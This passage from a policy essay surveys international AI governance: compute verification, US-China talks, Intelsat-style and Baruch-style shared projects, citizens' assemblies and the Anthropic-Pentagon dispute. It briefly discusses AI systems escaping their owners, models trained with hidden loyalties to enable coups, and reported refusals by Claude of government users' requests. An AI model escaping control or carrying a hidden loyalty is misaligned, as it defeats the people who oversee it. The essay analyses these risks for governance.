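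| H100s at the secret site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days |

A site with 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, could break MIRI's limit in less than two weeks, and spies might not find it. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need a much larger site or several years. But some of the strongest models of 2026 probably needed far fewer operations, so a dangerous model may not need a run that large.

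The methods that Baker and colleagues studied are meant for thousands of chips running for months, so they would not be enough to verify compliance at small sites. Satellite images wouldn't help much either, because a hundred chips fit inside an ordinary building.

People may be easier to track than small clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and believe that a few hundred of them are essential to frontier work. If several dozen of these people stopped publishing and moved to a remote town, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice. The draft would also let inspectors interview researchers and track where they work, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A few people working on a completely new approach with ordinary computers could still go unnoticed.

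No method of checking has to be perfect if several are used together. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and whistleblowers, interviews and spies would each detect cheating 40 per cent of the time. If the three methods are independent, all three would miss it 22 per cent of the time. If none finds anything, the chance that the rival is cheating falls to about 8 per cent. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state that feared subjugation had to be 91 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, so these checks would be just enough.

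The calculation is optimistic because the three methods are not really independent. A government that staffs a secret project with a few loyal people makes both whistleblowers and interviews less useful. Checks on chips and power use would fail for different reasons, so adding even one could be worth more than improving the interviews. Verification also works partly by deterring cheating, which the example leaves out.

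*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, may be the most thorough study of these questions. It examines several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics, so that its conclusions don't depend on friendly governments or future inventions. An article in Lawfare, which builds on a report about international AI verification, concludes that checking compliance is possible but not trivial, and points out that a nuclear-armed state may deliberately hide what it is doing.

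### Inspection and military secrets

Inspectors need to see enough to be convinced, but whatever they see may help a rival. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as proving that a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. That is fairly easy for something like road traffic data but much harder for state secrets.

Scher and colleagues resolve many of these conflicts in favour of openness. Developers of medium-sized models would have to show all their training code and data to inspectors, who could not take copies away. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. An American company might reasonably fear that Chinese officials would learn its methods, and China would have the same fear about American officials.

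Each government could use the register of chips to locate the other's computing power and target it in a war. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable, but a state that expects war would want to scatter its chips and keep some off the register, even if it had no plans to build superintelligence.

Armies and intelligence agencies would also object to foreign inspectors in their data centres. The draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Some such exception is probably unavoidable, because armies won't give the access a strict treaty would demand, but a government that wanted to cheat would do it at those sites.

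Technology might let states check each other's declarations without seeing the underlying records. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard. The inspected state would feed its records into the cluster, which would report only whether they matched its declaration. The two governments would have to trust only the cluster, but each would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware. Engineers have yet to build and test such a system for this purpose.

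The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras, seals and sensors to monitor nuclear material without learning everything about a plant. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares each of the agency's methods with AI verification. A seal could show that nobody had moved a chip, but not what the chip had computed, so AI inspectors would have to look more closely than nuclear inspectors at what their hosts were doing.

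Inspection can also threaten people inside a country, because officials who track researchers and approve training runs could abuse that power. Baker and colleagues recommend confining checks to large-scale computing. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, which would be worse. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is distant or impossible, the treaty would create the surveillance without preventing anything.

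### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but not limits on development. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue isn't necessarily about systems that exceed the best humans.

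It is unclear which incidents would count under the agreement and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, since it involved an American company's agents and did little damage.

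White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". A hotline can still be valuable between governments that intend to keep racing. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) considered the summit's modest steps important because working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

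The White House had promised the next exchange by November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main AI result Bessent announced afterwards was that both leaders had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement restricts how armies use AI but does not limit what laboratories can train.

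Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. But the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

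The American president's position leaves some room for a deal with China alone, since he objects to global rules and has already made two small bilateral agreements. But it rules out anything like MIRI's treaty, which requires an international body with authority over American data centres. His opposition to international regulation in any form is also an obstacle to the Global Call, whose deadline for agreed red lines is the end of December.

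The dispute over chips makes a larger agreement harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions could test the détente. Under MIRI's draft, states that accept inspection would be rewarded with access to chips, but the United States currently withholds them to stay ahead. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy because it is building its own chip industry. The more chips China makes for itself, the less Americans can learn about its computing power from the sales records of Nvidia and its suppliers.

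Official Chinese writing about the danger has become blunter. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This weakens the claim that Chinese leaders regard such fears as science fiction, and a government that shares them has more reason to accept a limit. But an essay does not commit the government to anything, and China is behind in AI, so it would benefit from rules that held back whoever is ahead. An offer to open some Chinese data centres to inspection would be much stronger evidence that China would accept a limit.

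Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take immediately, without waiting for a treaty. The incident channel matches one of these, a hotline between American and Chinese officials, and sharing methods for testing models is close to another. They also recommend that governments locate the world's AI chips, fund research on chips that can report their own use, and run trial inspections. Neither the September agreement nor the announcements from Shenzhen included a limit on training, a register of chips or a right to inspect. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still to settle.

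## A shared international project and the danger of concentrated power

A treaty that limits training leaves rival developers in place, and each must keep watching the others. Some scholars and campaigners propose replacing them with a shared institution that builds the most advanced AI and shares the results. Cheating would be easier to recognise, because any large training run outside the institution would break the rules, whatever its purpose. But the people in charge of the institution would have no competitor to restrain them.

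### Who would own it and who would vote

| Proposal | Owners | Voters | Who gets the results | Private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | Member states | Member states, one vote each | Everyone, through publication | Carry on as before |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states | Member states | The members | May build only narrower systems |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | States and companies, as shareholders | States, by size of shareholding | Shareholders, plus a portion for cooperative outsiders | Work for the project as contractors |
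| Public ownership | The public | Citizens | The public | Answer to the public |

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to a group of mostly European governments. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. An AI laboratory organized the same way could do useful safety research. But CERN has never had a monopoly on physics, and an AI laboratory like it would be one more competitor if it trained frontier models. Any army could use those models if the laboratory published them.

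In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The three did not try to show that governments would accept this ban or to explain how members would enforce it, so their plan needs the same inspections as a treaty.

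One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for public control of AI's "rules, goals, profits, and ownership". It argues that chief executives are trapped because each expects a competitor to move fast if they don't. Public ownership would answer the pope's complaint about private power, but it would not by itself end the race. Two publicly owned projects in rival countries can compete as hard as two companies, as the American and Soviet nuclear weapons programmes did.

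### How the satellite consortium worked

The most detailed proposal for a shared project is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes Intelsat's history. The United States could have built such a system alone in the early 1960s, but Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to own the satellites. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

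Votes depended on telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

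Intelsat achieved worldwide coverage in 1969. Its founding agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. So a leading power has agreed to share a strategic technology and later given up some control over it.

Intelsat is a less encouraging model for ending a race. The United States wanted it partly to win a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space, and the Soviet Union responded with a rival system. Armed forces also built their own satellites. The United States did give up votes in Intelsat, but satellites could not have helped it overpower the other members. A state that controlled superintelligence would have much less reason to return to negotiations.

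### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this history into a plan for general AI and eventually superintelligence, with a draft treaty:

- **Members.** There would be nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make Chinese membership more likely.
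- **Shares.** The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies would have no vote.
- **Decisions.** Most would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as which values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.
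- **Developers.** The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anyone else would need its permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations.
- **Outsiders.** Countries that keep the rules without joining would get cheap access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Others would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States could take most decisions alone and block any decision. Its power might be even greater because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is more than two thirds. The founders' consent would then be the only check on it in major decisions, but the text of the draft treaty does not require that consent.

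Outside countries would get very little. They would share 10 per cent of the shares, with half split equally among them and half in proportion to population. If every country followed the rules, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the shares, but a seat on the board requires an investment of more than 1 per cent.

The monopoly could also cover less AI development than it seems to. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ operations that would require permission. Forethought would let the project change the threshold as training methods improve, but the project would have to lower it a great deal to cover the models that companies sell now.

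The project would not slow development at first either. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to stop at dangerous moments. Forethought accepts that general AI would arrive sooner in exchange for more control over the process. This is Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use it for safety, with allies added. Under both plans, nobody can be sure that the leaders would use the lead that way when the time came.

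Forethought lists reasons for the United States to join an international project, including shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. US allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Forethought concedes that many of these demands are far from likely today and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe superintelligence is close.

### The Baruch Plan

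Governments last considered a monopoly of this kind in 1946. That January, the American secretary of state asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the committee's expert advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer influenced them most.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. If each country ran its own uranium plants and promised not to make bombs, the countries would still compete, and inspectors would have to guess at their intentions. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium supplies and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could do safer work, such as producing isotopes for medicine, under licence. Any national enrichment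 plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs and some time to respond.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch did so on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

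Both sides claimed to want a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, once the authority was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. Each plan required one country to make itself vulnerable first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb programme while the United States was still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

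The veto caused just as much trouble. Most members of the United Nations were friendly to the United States, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote and regarded the veto as its only protection. Acheson thought Baruch's demand was pointless as well as provocative, because if a great power was caught building bombs, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were.

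In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December the United Nations commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent, and the talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Which causes of failure apply to AI

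In the history of these talks that Hatz summarises, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on the growing hostility of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Stalin had also ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have refused any plan that stopped it.

The dispute over the order of steps would return in any negotiation about AI. China would ask why it should stop training its own models while Americans still controlled the strongest ones, and the United States would not hand those over before it could inspect Chinese data centres. The veto would also be hard to settle. MIRI's draft treaty gives both countries a veto, which weakens inspection, while Forethought's plan gives one only to the United States, which China would be unlikely to accept. Boudreaux and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, conclude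 that rivals won't regard a plan as fair if it makes one country's technological lead permanent. A plan that gives the United States a permanent majority in the only lawful AI project appears to do this.

Other conditions have changed, and some of the changes make agreement harder:

- In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the factories. Today it would have to take over or hire private companies, some of them worth more than a trillion dollars.
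- An inspector can watch a country dismantle a bomb. A company that hands over a model can keep a copy.
- The authority could separate medical isotopes from bomb material. A general AI model is both a product and a potential weapon.

On the other hand, an AI system might escape from its owner, unlike a bomb. Two governments that both fear this have a reason to cooperate that Truman and Stalin lacked. The American lead in AI is also smaller than the nuclear monopoly of 1946, so the United States has less to give up in a bargain, but China has less to gain.

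The nuclear powers eventually agreed to stop the bomb from spreading, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues think this became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. They doubt a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. The history is more useful as a lesson about timing. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951, fear of the bomb led serious people to discuss ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Forethought similarly argues for drafting its treaty now because a sudden scare could leave governments looking for a plan.

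### Whether one project is safer than several

Suppose that each of several independent projects has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe. With n projects, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project has an independent 5 per cent risk of an AI system escaping, the risk that at least one escapes from five projects is 23 per cent. Competition probably also raises the risk for each project by leaving less time for safety, which is why Armstrong and colleagues encouraged teams to merge. Rendall and colleagues add that a race between states could lead to war even if no AI system ever escaped.

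The calculation exaggerates the benefit of merging if laboratories use similar methods, because they would then tend to fail in similar ways. It also assumes that a single project would be as careful as each of the five. A project that outsiders cannot check might be less careful, and if its risk reached 23 per cent, it would be no safer than the five laboratories together.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the question for the United States and its allies. One project would reduce competition among Western companies. But a government could achieve some of that reduction by regulating several companies, and competition also gives companies a reason to expose one another's failures.

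The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the models or blockading Taiwan. A president who had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security is just as unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect but be a far more attractive target.

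Forethought's best guess was that merging would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. Its 2026 plan tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives, though it lists abuse of power among the main reasons for doubt. The two positions are compatible only if the foreign members could restrain the United States. Because the United States would hold a 52 per cent share, their ability to do so depends heavily on a few special rules.

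### How a monopoly could lead to a seizure of power

Competing companies have to sell their best systems to stay in business, so customers, rival laboratories and foreign governments get some of the benefit. A project with a monopoly could keep its strongest system for itself. Fewer outside experts would know enough to recognise misconduct, and those who did would no longer work for a competitor with something to gain by reporting it. The project would probably also work very closely with the American government, which would normally be one of the checks on it.

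In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also writing for Forethought, explain why this could destroy a democracy. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems do that work, a small group could seize power with far less help. It could openly train the systems to obey the head of an institution, hide loyalties in them, or use AI abilities that nobody else has. The argument is about future systems, and no past case supports it. But it requires only obedient systems and a few people willing to misuse them, not a superintelligence that escapes control.

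One party could seize control of a shared project in several ways. The host state could send troops into its data centres. The company that trains the models would understand them better than the governments that hired it, and could give them a hidden loyalty that the governments would struggle to find. A handful of officials with privileged access might do the same without the company or the governments knowing.

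*Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that a government can take over a company that becomes too powerful, or threaten to, but no higher authority can do the same to a government project. Other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. Those threats become less credible if the project includes all the countries that make the equipment. Bringing in allies therefore makes it harder for one member to dominate the others, but easier for the members together to dominate everyone else.

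### Dividing control

Forethought's 2026 plan is designed to make a seizure physically difficult. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use it.

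These measures are better than voting rules alone, because a government that ignores a vote would still lack part of the model. But they protect a stored model much better than one that is already running. They also depend on six independent governments, but at least four of the nine founders share intelligence with the United States and rely on it for defence. A switch that any founder could use would give a small country great power over the project, and a frightened government might use it by mistake.

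Other remedies reduce what the project does. The 2024 analysis suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and barring the project from lobbying politicians or buying media companies. But it also notes that a monopoly doesn't need such rules to survive and can drop them once it is powerful enough. Another note from Forethought proposes that international projects restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, so that companies could keep developing useful systems for forecasting or medicine. That would leave much more power outside the project, but a model that writes excellent software can probably help with AI research too, and Forethought isn't sure the abilities can be technically separated.

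A time limit is meant to stop the project from holding power permanently, while major benefits for countries outside it give them less reason to race or attack it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends both, along with fixed voting power. The draft treaty would require permanent rules by 2045, or within five years of general AI if that comes sooner. That delay is risky if the project can build superintelligence in the meantime, because until the rules are in place there is only a promise to rely on.

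Regularly replacing overseers would make them harder to win over. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions, the documents that set out an AI's values, from a pool that includes drafts by frontier companies. But the people who write the drafts and prepare the training would have a lot of influence over the choice. And a council that only chooses a model's values couldn't decide whether a company should train the model at all.

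### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

In September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for a slowdown, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) proposed a different kind of common institution. The Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments. In such assemblies, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. This one would help set the pace of AI without owning any, so it would avoid the danger of a monopoly.

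The argument starts from a race between companies within a larger race between states. American companies resist limits by pointing to China, so ending the race between states would remove their best excuse. Landemore and Tang regard both races as trust dilemmas, in which each side lacks confidence in the others. Building that confidence requires a way to check what each side is doing and a checker everyone believes. Evaluators inside the companies can do the checking, but the companies invited them and set the risk thresholds, so evaluators at American companies are unlikely to reassure Beijing.

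This identifies a gap in Amodei's plan. But verifying a technical fact requires expertise and access, so ordinary citizens would have to rely on the same evaluators. An assembly is better suited to judging what level of risk is acceptable, which is a question of values. Its independence would also be hard to guarantee in countries where the government controls who may take part and what they may say.

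A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described a route to a global assembly. It starts with a worldwide consultation in which AI models ask people what they want from the technology and what it should never do. The consultation could produce a draft within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible. A global assembly convened by the United Nations would make the final decision.

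The main attraction of having the AI companies run the first stage of the inquiry is that only they can reach a billion people quickly. The main problem is that they would be examining their own conduct. Landemore acknowledges that AI models are not neutral and cites a comparison in which many of them showed more extreme values than average people in 88 countries. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, believes that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

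### Whether assemblies can bind the powerful

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted the public, but each company decided what to ask and was not bound by the answers. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, which made it less biased in some areas. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published for Claude in January 2026, with help from Claude and a few outside experts. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public opinion. Landemore advised that programme and now considers it unfinished. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality.

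Governments have a mixed record of acting on what citizens' assemblies recommend. Landemore cites Ireland and France as proof that these assemblies work, and they do produce serious recommendations. An Irish assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens on climate change "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. The citizens rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

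A government can bind itself in advance, as British Columbia's did in 2004 when it promised a referendum on whatever voting system an assembly recommended. It held the referendum, but the proposal won 57.7 per cent of the vote, short of the 60 per cent the government had required. In both Ireland and British Columbia, the assembly's power came from a vote that the government had agreed to hold, and no such vote exists at the global level.

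Supporters of a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu among others, are more optimistic. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* credits more than 200 climate assemblies with driving more ambitious action. That number is evidence that the method has become popular, but not that governments would have acted less ambitiously without it. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is trying to give such assemblies a place in the United Nations' talks on AI governance, where they could at least put their recommendations to diplomats.

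An assembly that favoured a slower pace would tell American leaders little they don't already know. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway. An assembly's considered judgements may deserve more weight than poll answers, but they have no more power to change policy.

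A seat inside a company would give citizens more direct power. Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas earlier suggested that an assembly drawn from the whole world could replace or join OpenAI's appointed directors. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but when OpenAI's directors did so in 2023, he was reinstated after staff threatened to leave. Citizens chosen by lot would have a stronger claim to speak for the public, but they might have even less influence over the engineers.

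Landemore doesn't expect the global assembly's decisions to bind anyone as a treaty would. She compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades even though no court can enforce it and, she admits, many of its signatories violate it daily. She also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. That might persuade a small country, but the United States and its allies control most of the supply of both, so the United States, which has the most power to slow AI development, would also be the hardest country to punish.

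## Keeping AI out of weapons and mass surveillance

One proposal would leave developers free to compete and ban only the uses of AI that most directly give some people power over others. This is more modest than a shared project or a citizens' assembly, which would change who controls AI development. The debate is mostly about two of these uses, mass surveillance and weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Pope Leo, Trump and Xi agree that people should stay involved in at least the major military decisions.

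A company can set limits on the use of AI in weapons and mass surveillance in its terms of use, a legislature can write them into law, and states can agree on them in a treaty. Terms of use work only if the customer can't easily buy elsewhere. A law works only if a government is willing to restrict its own army and police, and a treaty works only if the countries that have the weapons join it.

### Anthropic's two conditions

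American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

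Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. That objection may not apply to better models. His objection to surveillance will last longer because it concerns the law. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. No team of analysts could read all those records, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost everyone, and existing law does little to prevent this.

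On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

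The contract at stake was small, worth up to $200 million over two years, or roughly an eighth of 1 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the October rate. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its revenue still grew fast, so a leading company could afford this refusal, at least while it had so many other customers.

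### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Lin did not believe officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. It also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

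On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin had considered similar evidence and found it weak. In Lin's account, the refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

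Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of two different laws. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law before the Washington court covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not require proof of bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk simply for being willing to enforce its contract. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but the warning follows from the majority's definition. The courts also disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority found that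 the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, though MeriTalk explained in April that contractors may still use it for other customers.

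### Who should decide

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic forbade. Its spokesman Sean Parnell pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and said the Pentagon did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a report carried by radio station WFMD. The Pentagon objected to a company having a say at all. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

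This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. There is also a practical difficulty. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits, but an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer.

Anthropic replies that a seller may decline to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Thayer (2026), a critic of the California ruling, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". Lin agreed in turn that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. So the lawsuits are mostly about how far the government may punish a supplier that refuses. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the Pentagon from buying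 a model without the two limits.

The limits were also weaker than the dispute made them seem. They were only written terms, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut down a model it had already delivered. Restrictions trained into the model would be harder to ignore, but the appeals court treated such restrictions as a security risk. A company's limit is therefore either easy for an army to break or a plausible reason for the army to reject the product. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, so everyone else had to rely on the American government's restraint.

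### What the other suppliers did

Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said the agreement reflected the same two principles: no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his judgement was not impartial. But OpenAI would face the same difficulty as Anthropic if a dispute arose over what the Pentagon was doing on its own classified systems.

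Google once went further than either company. After its employees protested against a Pentagon project in 2018, it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. A group of OpenAI and Google employees still filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did a group of Catholic moral theologians.

Suppliers therefore face race dynamics over contract terms. A supplier that insists on a limit loses the business to one that doesn't, and the customer ends up with much the same technology. The suppliers could avoid this by all insisting on the same limits, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer would raise the same antitrust problem as the slowdown. The Pentagon could also run an open-weight model without any supplier's cooperation.

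### Limits in national law

Congress could write Anthropic's two conditions into law. The law would bind every supplier, and elected representatives would set the terms instead of a company. Allowing "all lawful uses" would then be much safer, because the law itself would contain the limits.

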